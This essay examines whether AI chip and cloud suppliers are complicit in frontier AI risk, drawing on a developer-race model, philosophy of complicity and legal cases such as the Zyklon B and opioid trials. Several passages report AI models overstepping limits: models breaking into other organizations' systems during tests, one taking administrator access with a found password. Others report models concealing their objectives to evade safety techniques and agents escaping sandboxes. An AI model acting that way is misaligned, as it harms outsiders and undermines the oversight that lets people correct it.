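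Using an idea may take more compute than discovering it. An earlier estimate was that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations of those years in small experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*). Some innovations help mainly in large models, including the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives Gundlach and colleagues' estimates of the transformer's advantage over the design it replaced: sixfold at 10¹⁵ operations, 28-fold at 10¹⁷ and about 91-fold at the scale of its first use in 2017. A developer limited to small runs would have missed most of that benefit.

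Most of these estimates also count better data as algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of each year's published methods and data. Between 2019 and 2025, improvements in data raised efficiency 12-fold and improvements in the models raised it 3.7-fold. Withholding chips wouldn't take away data that a developer already has. The study's training runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, though, so they probably understate improvements in model design that work best at scale.

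These findings make it likely that a refusal would slow a developer by months, and perhaps by years if the developer lost most of its compute for a long time. A refusal would most hinder experiments and widespread use of the developer's models, which require many chips continuously.

### How the number of developers affects risk

A delay is useful if it gives people time to make AI safer, but it can also change how the remaining developers behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers' behavior as a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

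A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. Against that, it has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, in which case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, so se/μ = 1/n. The chance of disaster is then:

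**1 − s = 1 − μ/(en)**

If μ is at least en, every team chooses full safety and the risk is zero. Otherwise each additional team raises the risk, because every team is then less likely to win and has less to lose by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everyone's (public information). The table gives the chance of disaster when e = 0.5, calculated from their formulas.

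| Teams | No information, μ = 1 | Public, μ = 1 | Private, μ = 1 | Private, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% | 56% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% | 63% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 72% | 1.3% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except in the last column. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners, and with private information only teams that know they are weak take risks. Adding teams then makes it less likely that a weak one wins.

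In this model, a refusal that drove one developer out of the race would usually make a disaster less likely, but if the refused chips went to a newcomer, a disaster could become more likely. A seller mostly has an interest in keeping developers in the race, because in the contest model it earns more when many closely matched developers compete.

It also matters which developer the supplier refuses. With public information, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, the second team's is 0.6 and e is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the risk is 40%. If a refusal reduces the leader's capability to 0.7, its lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 80%. If the refusal instead reduces the second team's capability to 0.5, and no other team is stronger, the risk falls to 20%.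 A supplier that refused the most advanced developer because its models were the most worrying could therefore increase the risk.

Leads among AI developers may be short enough for the delay from one supplier's refusal to matter. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of capability of one another, when the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year. That gap is a little over four months of progress, about the delay a developer would face from losing half its compute.

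The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes a single race with one winner, in which the teams have no way to agree on a slowdown. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that compute could help with such an agreement because it is easier to verify than most other parts of AI research. The model also assumes that safety work does nothing but slow a team down. In reality it uses accelerators too, and a developer short of them might cut its testing first.

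### Whether a sale that makes no difference can be wrong

Suppose the supplier is right that the developer would get the same chips anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 essay, cited here in its Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because someone else would otherwise take it, and gives British arms sales to South Africa as another example. He points out that the excuse would work equally well for a hired killer, since someone is always willing to do the job.

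Glover nevertheless accepts part of it. He judges actions by their consequences, and *Making No Difference* (Pomona College, 2021) explains that he concludes an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. But he thinks people overlook many of the differences they make. A scientist who refuses to do weapons research can do something more useful, and may make that research less respectable. Glover admits that most people's refusals attract little attention, but one by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. Nvidia is prominent enough that its refusal would be much more like Russell's. If it refused to supply a leading developer over safety, governments and other suppliers would want to know why, and some might follow. Other suppliers might instead profit by serving the abandoned customer, so a supplier can't assume that its example would spread.

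A supplier may also say its contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers this with a story about 100 bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every villager's plate. No bandit now does any villager noticeable harm, but all 100 villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it. If ten suppliers each provide 10,000 of a developer's 100,000 accelerators, and the harm grows in proportion to compute, each supplier is responsible for a tenth of the harm.

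Other harms happen only above a sharp threshold. Suppose the developer needs 80,000 accelerators to build a dangerous model. If one supplier refuses, the developer still has 90,000 and builds the model anyway, so it takes three refusals, which leave it with 70,000, to stop it. If a supplier is certain that the other nine will sell, Glover's reasoning gives it no objection to selling too, apart from the effects of its example.

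Suppliers are rarely certain that refusing a sale would change nothing. Shelly Kagan argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that a small chance of making a large difference can be reason enough to act. If a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25, a shopper who buys one has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order, so the expected effect is one more chicken. Similarly, suppose TSMC adds a packaging line for every million accelerators that customers want. An order for 100,000 has a 1 in 10 chance of triggering a new line, so its expected effect is 100,000 more accelerators. A refusal that only moves chips between buyers today might therefore reduce the number that exist in a few years.

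Mark Budolfson has objected that real supply chains have slack, which can make the chance of triggering an order much smaller than Kagan's arithmetic implies. This objection is strong in a shortage, because if buyers are already waiting for five million accelerators, TSMC will want to build the production line with or without one developer's order for 100,000. Julia Nefsky has questioned whether there is always a threshold to cross, since in some cases no single contribution seems to make anyone noticeably worse off. Kagan's argument fits chips better because chipmakers do make decisions about factories and production lines, but the supplier still has to estimate how likely its order is to change one of those decisions.

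In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), William MacAskill argued that someone can do more good by taking a lucrative but morally controversial job and donating much of the salary than by working for a charity. If someone else would have taken the job anyway, the person who takes it adds only the harm they do beyond what the other worker would have done. A supplier can argue similarly that if it withdrew, a less careful seller would take its place.

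Critics worry that this reasoning would excuse almost any job, which is close to Glover's point about the hired killer. MacAskill himself later advised against nearly all jobs that do serious direct harm, writing with Benjamin Todd for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The argument also requires the person who takes the job to behave better than the replacement would. A supplier could do this by spending some of its profit on safety research or by making careful testing a condition of sale. Nvidia's reported conditions for cloud providers don't include safety testing, so Nvidia hasn't shown that it is better in this respect than the seller who would replace it.

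Some people think a supplier should refuse even if the developer will get its chips regardless. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Bernard Williams defended a related idea with the story of a traveler who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The soldiers offer to free nineteen if he shoots one himself. Williams thought it wasn't obvious that the traveler should accept, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Glover replies that a traveler who refuses avoids killing anyone himself, but lets nineteen people die whom he could have saved.

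That reply is weaker against a supplier that refuses. If a rival sells the same chips, nobody dies because of the refusal, and the supplier's own shareholders and staff bear most of the loss. Refusing could still do harm if the rival were less careful or if the chips went to a more dangerous developer. Otherwise, a supplier that objects to what a customer is building can refuse the order without harming outsiders.

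## When helping a customer makes the supplier share the blame

If it is wrong for a compute supplier to sell to a reckless developer, that is usually because the sale helps the developer do something wrong, such as training or releasing a dangerous model. Philosophers call this complicity, which means sharing responsibility for someone else's wrong by contributing to it.

Suppose a developer releases a model despite good evidence that it is dangerous. The developer causes the harm and commits the wrong. If a cloud provider's managers plan the release with the developer and agree to skip the safety tests, they and the developer commit the wrong jointly. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, hold that each partner is fully responsible for the wrong, which is worse than being complicit in it. A chip supplier that sells the accelerators knowing what they are for is complicit.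 A pension fund that buys the developer's shares afterwards profits from the wrong but doesn't help anyone commit it.

Profiting from someone else's wrongdoing can also be wrong. Gardner's *Complicity and Causality* (2007) gives the example of multinational companies that profit from cheap infrastructure in a country that used slaves to build it. But a compute supplier profits from the same sale that helps the developer, so critics can object to the help itself.

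### Intending to take part, or making a contribution

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that people who intentionally take part in what a group does are accountable for it, however little difference their own part makes. He developed this account for harms that large groups cause together, such as the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. So many aircraft took part that each crew could truthfully say the city would have burned without them. Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that common sense, by contrast, seems to excuse everyone in such a case, because people normally answer only for harms they could control and made a difference to.

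This makes intention very important. *Kutz (2000) Complicity (3) Acting Together* (Soyo_Kim, 2025) reproduces a passage in which Kutz describes two partners who rob a bank with a shotgun. The dealer who sold it should have checked the buyer's police record but didn't. By Kutz's test, the dealer isn't one of the robbers because he never meant to take part in a robbery, but he is still at fault for skipping the check. A chip designer that sells standard servers to a neocloud is in a similar position. A cloud provider that works with a developer to train a particular model does intend to take part, so if the training is wrong, the provider can't excuse itself by saying another cloud would have done the same.

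*Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2011) extends Kutz's principle to people who knowingly take part, even if they don't share the group's aim. That would include many more suppliers.

Gardner, a legal philosopher, thinks complicity always requires a causal contribution. Someone who pays a hitman causes a death through him. Only the hitman does the killing, but each is responsible for his own act. So a supplier isn't cleared just because the developer chose freely.

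A supplier can be complicit in what a customer does even if the customer could have done it without the supplier's help. If a burglar breaks in with borrowed tools, the lender is complicit even if the burglar could have got in without them. If the tools didn't help, the lender only tried to assist. A developer that trains a model on a supplier's chips has used that supplier's help, even if it could have bought chips elsewhere.

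Gardner applies this to an arms dealer who says somebody else would make the sale. Each dealer has to justify his own deals. He might do so by showing that he prevents worse ones, but only if he sells for that reason. A compute supplier that claims to keep out a less careful rival would have to show that this is why it sells, perhaps by turning away customers that refuse its safety conditions.

Gardner also accepts that failing to prevent a wrong can amount to complicity. He doesn't think everyone must constantly police everyone else, because people can usually control their own conduct better than other people's. That reason applies more to a chip factory than to a cloud provider, which knows its customer and can disconnect the machines.

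### Lepora and Goodin's formula

Chiara Lepora, a doctor, and Robert Goodin, a philosopher, treat complicity as a matter of degree. They make blame depend on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the helper is for helping, how much the help contributes, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an essay on Joseph Reagle's website, gives their formula as:

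**CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)**

- CB is the helper's blameworthiness.
- BF, the badness factor, measures the wrong itself, not the character of the person who commits it.
- RF, the responsibility factor, depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew it was contributing, and knew that the act it contributed to was wrong. A helper that could and should have known counts as knowing.
- CF, the contribution factor, depends on how essential the help was, how close it came to the wrong, whether the helper could reverse it, when it came, and what part the helper had in making or following the plan.
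- SP is the extent to which the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a lot to the robbery but has no real choice, so RF is zero and so is the blame. In another case, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim kills a woman. Lepora and Goodin conclude that Jim does the worse thing but Sam is more to blame, because Jim acts under duress.

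Nobody has units for badness or shared purpose, so the formula works better as a checklist than as a calculation. Its second term, RF × SP, includes neither badness nor contribution, so taken literally, sharing a shoplifter's purpose would add as much blame as sharing a murderer's. However, Lepora and Goodin require at least a possible contribution before they call anyone complicit, so merely approving of a crime does not make a person complicit.

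A helper with a high score may still be right to help. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, argue that contributing to a wrong can be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. For example, an aid agency might have to give supplies to a warlord to reach starving people. They would still call the help wrong, but less wrong than letting people starve. A supplier could defend a sale the same way if the sale really did make a catastrophe less likely.

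### Causing, contributing and being linked to harm

In June 2011, the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, international standards that cover a company's part in other people's abuses. The principles, published by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR), distinguish companies that cause or contribute to harm from companies directly linked to it through their products or business relationships. Ruggie (2016), who drafted the principles, explained in a letter about labor standards what each kind of involvement requires. The table applies these distinctions to AI.

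| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | A cloud provider's own model breaks into a hospital's computers | Prevent or stop the harm and help repair it |
| Contributes to it | The provider offers a developer a discount for launching before its safety tests are finished | Stop contributing, use its influence to reduce any remaining harm, and help repair it |
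| Is directly linked to it | A chip designer's standard product ends up in that developer's data center | Use its influence to reduce the harm, try to gain more influence if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship |

A company can contribute to harm when its purchasing decisions encourage its suppliers to cut corners on labor standards, an example Ruggie takes from an International Labour Organization paper. A cloud provider could put similar pressure on a developer through revenue targets or launch dates.

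A supplier that is only linked to a harm must still respond to it, but it doesn't have to refuse the customer as soon as a problem appears. This is more practical than what most critics demand, but it is hard to enforce because the principles are non-binding (Debevoise and Enodo Rights, *Practical Definitions of Cause, Contribute, and Directly Linked*, 2017).

### The case against suppliers

Critics can combine these ideas into an argument with four premises:

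1. Frontier AI development imposes a serious, unjustified risk on other people.
2. Compute contributes substantially to that risk.
3. Suppliers know this, or could and should know it.
4. Suppliers could refuse to sell at a cost they can bear.

If all four claims are true, suppliers that keep selling are complicit and have no good excuse. A supplier can rebut this argument by showing that any one of the claims is false.

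### Whether developers impose an unjustified risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend an extreme version of the first premise in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that developers don't write a model's goals. Training adjusts the parameters until the model behaves well, and many different goals could produce the same good behavior. Similarly, evolution favored ancestors who ate sugary food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI far more intelligent than people to want things its makers never intended, to have no reason to keep humans alive, and to win any conflict, so nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

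Each step is open to dispute. Developers may be able to find a model's dangerous goals before it is powerful enough to act on them, for instance by using weaker models to check stronger ones. But the first premise can hold even if catastrophe is not certain. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Even a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

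People accept some serious risks, such as those from cars, because of the benefits. AI could also bring large benefits, including new medicines. However, most people exposed to the risks of AI never agreed to them, and nobody could compensate them for the worst outcomes. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Developers such as Anthropic can reply that having a careful company at the frontier lowers the risk. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes the dangers at length but rejects the belief that disaster is inevitable. If, for example, the chance of catastrophe were 10% with Anthropic and 12% without it, Anthropic would make everyone safer, even though one of its own models might cause the catastrophe.

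Outsiders can't check those numbers, and competition gives some reason to doubt them. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its models' capabilities could improve faster than its safety measures. An earlier account of the prospectus, The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), reports that the company also described the returns on its safety spending as unclear. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September, accusing frontier developers of "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

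Even if Anthropic's defense succeeds, it is of little use to a neutral supplier, because it relies on Anthropic being safer than its rivals. A supplier that sells to both Anthropic and those rivals can use the defense for only some of its sales.

Huang rejects the first premise. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) reports that he called the idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense" in July. In September he called other AI leaders irresponsible for talking about it and said governments should regulate actual harm, not theoretical harm. He compared AI with cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. In *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), Huang responds to AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will cause societal collapse. He says the number isn't based on research and that such predictions do harm by frightening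 young people away from college.

Huang is right that nobody has measured these probabilities. Hinton calls such estimates a "wild guess". But weak evidence for 10% isn't evidence for zero, and Huang's own figure of zero covers only the years to 2030. The comparison with cars also holds only if people will be able to learn from accidents, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

Some of the harm has already happened. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it found to get administrator access, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their tasks. This was far less serious than extinction, but it affected outsiders who hadn't agreed to take part in the tests.

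### How much compute adds to the risk

Developers' statements support the second premise. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that without enough compute it "may be unable to train models that remain competitive". Yudkowsky and Soares want an international authority to monitor anyone who owns more than about eight of the best GPUs of 2024, because they think chips are the easiest part of AI development to control.

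Anthropic (2026) also uses compute to identify which developers need regulating. In June it proposed legal duties for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. Suppliers can point out that these duties would fall on developers. The compute threshold is low, however. In the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training, an H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about four weeks, which would cost about $20 million at $3 per chip per hour. A dangerous model could therefore come from an order so small that a cloud provider selling billions of dollars of compute might not notice it.

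A supplier might argue that compute makes a model capable, while the developer's decisions make it safe or dangerous. A developer can use the same accelerators to train a model, test it for dangerous behavior or translate a document. That is a good reason to blame the developer more than the supplier, but it doesn't show that the supplier contributed nothing. A stronger objection is that better algorithms reduce the compute a developer needs, although a developer that lost most of its compute for years would probably still fall well behind.

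### What suppliers know and say about AI risk

Suppliers almost certainly knew about the developers' warnings. Anthropic devoted 93 pages of its prospectus to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", compared with SpaceX's 38. Nolan reports that Anthropic says its models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, in part by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions. Amazon and Google had large investments to protect, so they had good reason to read these warnings closely.

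A supplier could reply that companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus so that investors can't later complain about a missing warning. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic mentions extinction too briefly and plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. Amodei has also given similar warnings when no securities law required them. In January 2026 he published an essay of nearly 20,000 words in which he said humanity was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, according to The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026).

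Several suppliers have acknowledged serious risks from AI themselves, so they can't easily claim that the idea is new to them. In May 2024 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Samsung signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and Nvidia joined later. The signatories promised to decide what level of severe risk from their own models would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the underlying risk of AI causing human extinction was "pretty high", though he was optimistic that people would unite to prevent it. Musk has put the chance of AI ending badly at 10% to 20%.

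Hong reports that in September 2026 Nvidia launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which confines AI agents to isolated environments, limits their access to files and networks, and monitors them from separate hardware. Nvidia says the monitor can stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to escape. An Nvidia vice president said the platform could have prevented OpenAI's models from hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the press release, Huang said AI's potential would "only be realized if we solve AI safety". So Nvidia knows that AI agents can break out of their restrictions and that the problem isn't solved, but Huang doesn't expect it to lead to a catastrophe.

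Huang can consistently hold both views, but Lepora and Goodin's test is whether a supplier could and should have known. The test requires a company to try harder to find out when more is at stake and information is easy to get. Nvidia could pay outside experts to assess its largest customers' safety plans and publish the findings. If the experts agreed with Huang, his denial would be much stronger. For now, the public mostly has to rely on conflicting statements from him and from people who build the models.

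### What refusing would cost

Nvidia could afford to lose some orders. Even if it couldn't resell the chips, refusing a $5 billion order would cost it only about 4% of its gross profit for the October quarter. Adding a safety condition to a contract could cost even less, because a developer that met it would still buy the chips.

Other suppliers would find it harder to refuse a customer. SpaceX gets over a third of its revenue from one customer, apparently Anthropic. A neocloud that borrowed to build a data center for OpenAI could go bankrupt if it turned OpenAI away. It would also have to break its contract, so it has to do most of its checking before it signs. And a refusal that stopped a developer would hurt the developer's users as well as the supplier, because they would lose a service they value.

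Governments might retaliate too. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Trump has also called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, so he would be unlikely to sympathize with a chip supplier that refused to sell to an American developer out of fear of an AI takeover. But Anthropic survived, and its revenue grew rapidly over the following months. A large supplier could probably survive refusing a customer too, at least if it didn't refuse the whole industry.

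How large a loss a supplier should accept to avoid a sale depends mainly on the first premise. If the sale adds noticeably to a 10% risk of human extinction, the supplier should accept a very large loss. If Huang is right, it has no reason to accept any. So suppliers and critics can agree on almost every fact about the chip market and still disagree about whether the sales are wrong.

### A factory, a chip designer and a cloud provider

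Even if all four premises are true, suppliers would differ in how much blame they deserve. The table applies Lepora and Goodin's factors to TSMC, to Nvidia selling standard products, and to Amazon, which runs very large clusters of its own Trainium chips for Anthropic and owns part of the company.

| Factor | TSMC | Nvidia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what its help is for | Knows it makes AI chips, but rarely which developer will use them | Often knows which cloud provider and developer will use them | Knows the developer, the site and the scale of use |
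| How essential the help is | Very hard to replace | Hard to replace in a shortage | Replaceable, but moving takes time |
| Closeness to the wrong | Several companies away | Often one company away | The developer's models run on its machines |
| Ability to reverse the help | Very little after shipment | Little after delivery | Can disconnect the machines |
| Part in the plan | Makes chips to its customers' designs | Sells a standard product | Builds clusters for the developer |
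| Shared purpose | Little | Little | Gains if this developer succeeds |

TSMC makes the most essential contribution but knows the least about how it is used. To illustrate how this affects the result with invented numbers, suppose the wrong has a badness of 1, and responsibility and contribution are 0.4 and 0.5 for TSMC, 0.8 and 0.5 for Nvidia, and 0.9 and 0.6 for Amazon. The first part of the formula then gives TSMC a score of 0.20, Nvidia 0.40 and Amazon 0.54. If Amazon also has a shared purpose of 0.5, its score rises to 0.99.

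Amazon's score depends heavily on what counts as a shared purpose. Amazon wants Anthropic to build excellent models and make money, and neither company wants a catastrophe. If the wrong is causing a disaster, neither has a wrongful purpose to share. But if the wrong is building a powerful model without adequate safeguards, an investor that urges the developer to build it quickly does share that purpose. To show that Amazon has done this, critics would need to know what it asks Anthropic to do, because owning shares isn't enough evidence.

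Amazon can disconnect the machines if a contract turns out to be a mistake, which counts in its favor when it signs. But if it later learns that a training run is dangerous and lets it continue, that ability becomes a reason to blame Amazon. A chip designer that learns the same thing after delivery can do much less.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* contrasts a researcher who improves facial recognition with consultants who customize and install a system that helps an oppressive government track innocent people. The researcher contributes to the harm, while the consultants join in committing it. A cloud provider that builds a cluster to a developer's specifications is somewhere between them. It adapts its product to the customer's project, but it usually doesn't decide how to test the model or when to release it. If it helped make those decisions, its role would be more like the consultants'.

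In the UN's terms, TSMC would probably be linked to the harm and Amazon would probably contribute to it. Nvidia's position could vary by deal. Selling a server to a neocloud seems to link Nvidia to the harm, but guaranteeing the value of a campus for OpenAI in return for exclusive chip sales is much closer to contributing to it.

### Responsibility without blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that assigning blame often misses how large systems cause harm. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) uses the example of sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which passed the order to a Filipino exporter, which hired a contractor, which divided the work among many factories and home workers. Most of these companies were under pressure to deliver cheaply, and those at the top often had no legal responsibility for conditions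 at the bottom. Young calls the result a structural injustice, in which people following normal rules and pursuing ordinary goals together leave large groups exposed to domination or deprivation.

Young argues that everyone whose actions contribute to such a system shares a responsibility to reform it, even if they did nothing blameworthy. She calls this the social connection model and contrasts it with the liability model, under which responsibility falls on whoever caused a particular harm. Responsibility under her model is mainly forward-looking. It includes questioning whether the normal rules are themselves unjust, and people must act together to meet it because none of them can change the system alone.

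The AI race partly fits Young's description. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, and a supplier that refuses an order may see a competitor fill it. Both can behave normally while the risk of catastrophe grows. But Young was writing about systems that benefit some groups at the expense of others, whereas a catastrophe could kill the suppliers too. Her account applies more directly to the concentration of wealth and power that Anthropic warns AI could cause.

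Young expects more of some participants than others, according to their power, their privilege, their interest in change and their ability to act with others, the four factors listed in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, a critique of her theory. By these standards compute suppliers should do a lot. TSMC, ASML and Nvidia each have unusual power over who can build AI. They profit from the race, so they can afford to help make it safer. One percent of Nvidia's net income in the October quarter was $653 million. They are also few enough to coordinate, although competition law may limit what they can agree.

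Suppliers could pay for independent safety testing, agree on common minimum conditions for very large orders, and develop ways to verify how much compute each developer uses. Verification would be especially useful because developers that want to slow down together need to know whether their rivals are keeping to the agreement. Suppliers could do all this without deciding which developer deserves to win.

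On Young's account, lobbying also matters more than most individual sales, because it affects the rules for every developer. Huang, who prefers existing laws to new AI regulation, needn't support every proposed safety law to meet Young's standard. But if he opposes them all, he should help find another way for developers to slow down without losing to less careful rivals.

*Why the Social Connection Model Fails* argues that taking part in a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for being responsible for changing it. For example, a rich company with no AI business might be better able to pay for safety testing than a small firm that makes cooling pipes for data centers. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that the social connection model understates real guilt, such as that of American voters who re-elected George W. Bush during the Iraq war.

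The second objection matters more for suppliers. A cloud provider could give generously to safety research and describe AI risk as everyone's problem, while avoiding questions about a contract it should have refused. But Young meant her model to supplement the liability model, not replace it. A provider that knowingly hosted a reckless training run would still be to blame, however much it had donated.

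## When courts and lawmakers hold suppliers responsible

Courts rarely hold a seller responsible for what a customer does with a lawful product, even if the seller could have foreseen it. The main exceptions are sellers that knew about a particular crime and kept supplying the people committing it, and sellers that ignored a legal duty to look out for suspicious orders. California's legislature tried to give cloud providers a similar duty in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill. The main AI laws now in force put their duties on developers.

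### The companies that sold Zyklon B

Zyklon B was a pesticide that gave off hydrogen cyanide, and armies and shipping companies used it to kill lice and other vermin. The SS also used it to murder around a million people, most of them Jews, at Auschwitz and other camps. Bruno Tesch's Hamburg company distributed Zyklon B in the eastern half of Germany, and the SS was one of its customers.

A British military court tried Tesch in March 1946, along with his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and a technician, Joachim Drosihn. The prosecution had to prove that the SS had killed Allied nationals with the gas, that Tesch's company had supplied it, and that the defendants knew what it was for. The two sides argued mostly about what the defendants knew. A former bookkeeper testified that he had read a travel report in which Tesch described advising officials on how to kill Jews with gas and offering to train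 the SS. Tesch denied knowing about the killings. The court sentenced him and Weinbacher to death and acquitted Drosihn, who had no say over the company's sales.

The chemical company IG Farben owned a large part of Degesch, which controlled the production of Zyklon B. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted three IG Farben directors who had helped supervise Degesch. The judges accepted that the SS had used Degesch's gas for mass murder, but found no proof that the directors knew this or had much influence over how Degesch was run. Large shipments to the camps didn't prove that they knew, because crowded camps also needed a lot of pesticide.

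An SS officer told Gerhard Peters, who managed Degesch, that the gas was for killing people and asked him to leave out the irritant that warned users of a leak. A Frankfurt court convicted Peters in 1949, but he was acquitted in 1955 because nobody could show that the SS had used those deliveries to kill anyone.

In 2005, a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat for selling Iraq a product with even more ordinary uses. He had supplied more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol, which textile companies use in dyeing and Iraq used to make mustard gas. The court found him complicit in war crimes because he knew Iraq would turn the chemical into weapons. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the prosecution hadn't proved that he knew of any genocidal intent.

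These verdicts suggest that a compute supplier's managers would not be criminally liable just for being generally aware of AI risk. Owning a stake in a developer, as Amazon does in Anthropic, would not make them liable either, unless they also knew about a crime and could influence it.

### Sugar, morphine and opioid pills

American courts judge a seller partly by the kind of goods it sells. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that selling sugar and yeast to an illegal distiller doesn't by itself make the seller part of a bootlegging conspiracy. Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States*, the Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a company that sold morphine by mail to a doctor in South Carolina.

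The doctor was buying up to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. The federal narcotics bureau had told the company that an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so at his peak he was buying about 360 times that amount. The company kept selling to him and offered discounts for bulk orders. The Court reasoned that sugar has many innocent uses but morphine is a restricted drug, so a jury could infer from such orders that the seller knew about the illegal trade and wanted it to continue.

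Federal regulations now explicitly require opioid distributors to run a system that detects orders of unusual size, pattern or frequency, and to report those orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). In *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017), an appeals court confirmed that a distributor also may not ship a suspicious order unless it investigates and resolves the suspicion.

Some drug distributors did little to report suspicious orders. McKesson filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 of them as suspicious. It agreed to pay a $150 million penalty in 2017. McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen later agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years to settle claims by state and local governments, without admitting wrongdoing. In 2022 a jury convicted Laurence Doud, the former chief executive of a smaller distributor,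 of conspiring to traffic drugs, and a judge sentenced him to 27 months in prison.

Judges have disagreed about whether distributors must also pay for the wider damage. The city of Huntington, West Virginia, and its county sued the three big distributors, which had shipped about 81 million opioid pills there over eight years. A trial judge ruled for the distributors in 2022, partly because they had supplied licensed pharmacies that filled doctors' prescriptions. An appeals court revived the case in October 2025.

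Accelerators are much more like sugar than like morphine, because most buyers use them for something harmless. A huge order isn't very suspicious either, because the largest customers buy hundreds of thousands of chips at a time. The opioid rules work because regulators know roughly how much morphine a doctor needs, and nobody has a comparable estimate of how many chips an AI developer needs. Lawmakers could still require cloud providers to check any customer renting enough machines to train a frontier model.

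### Twitter, Smith & Wesson and equal treatment of customers

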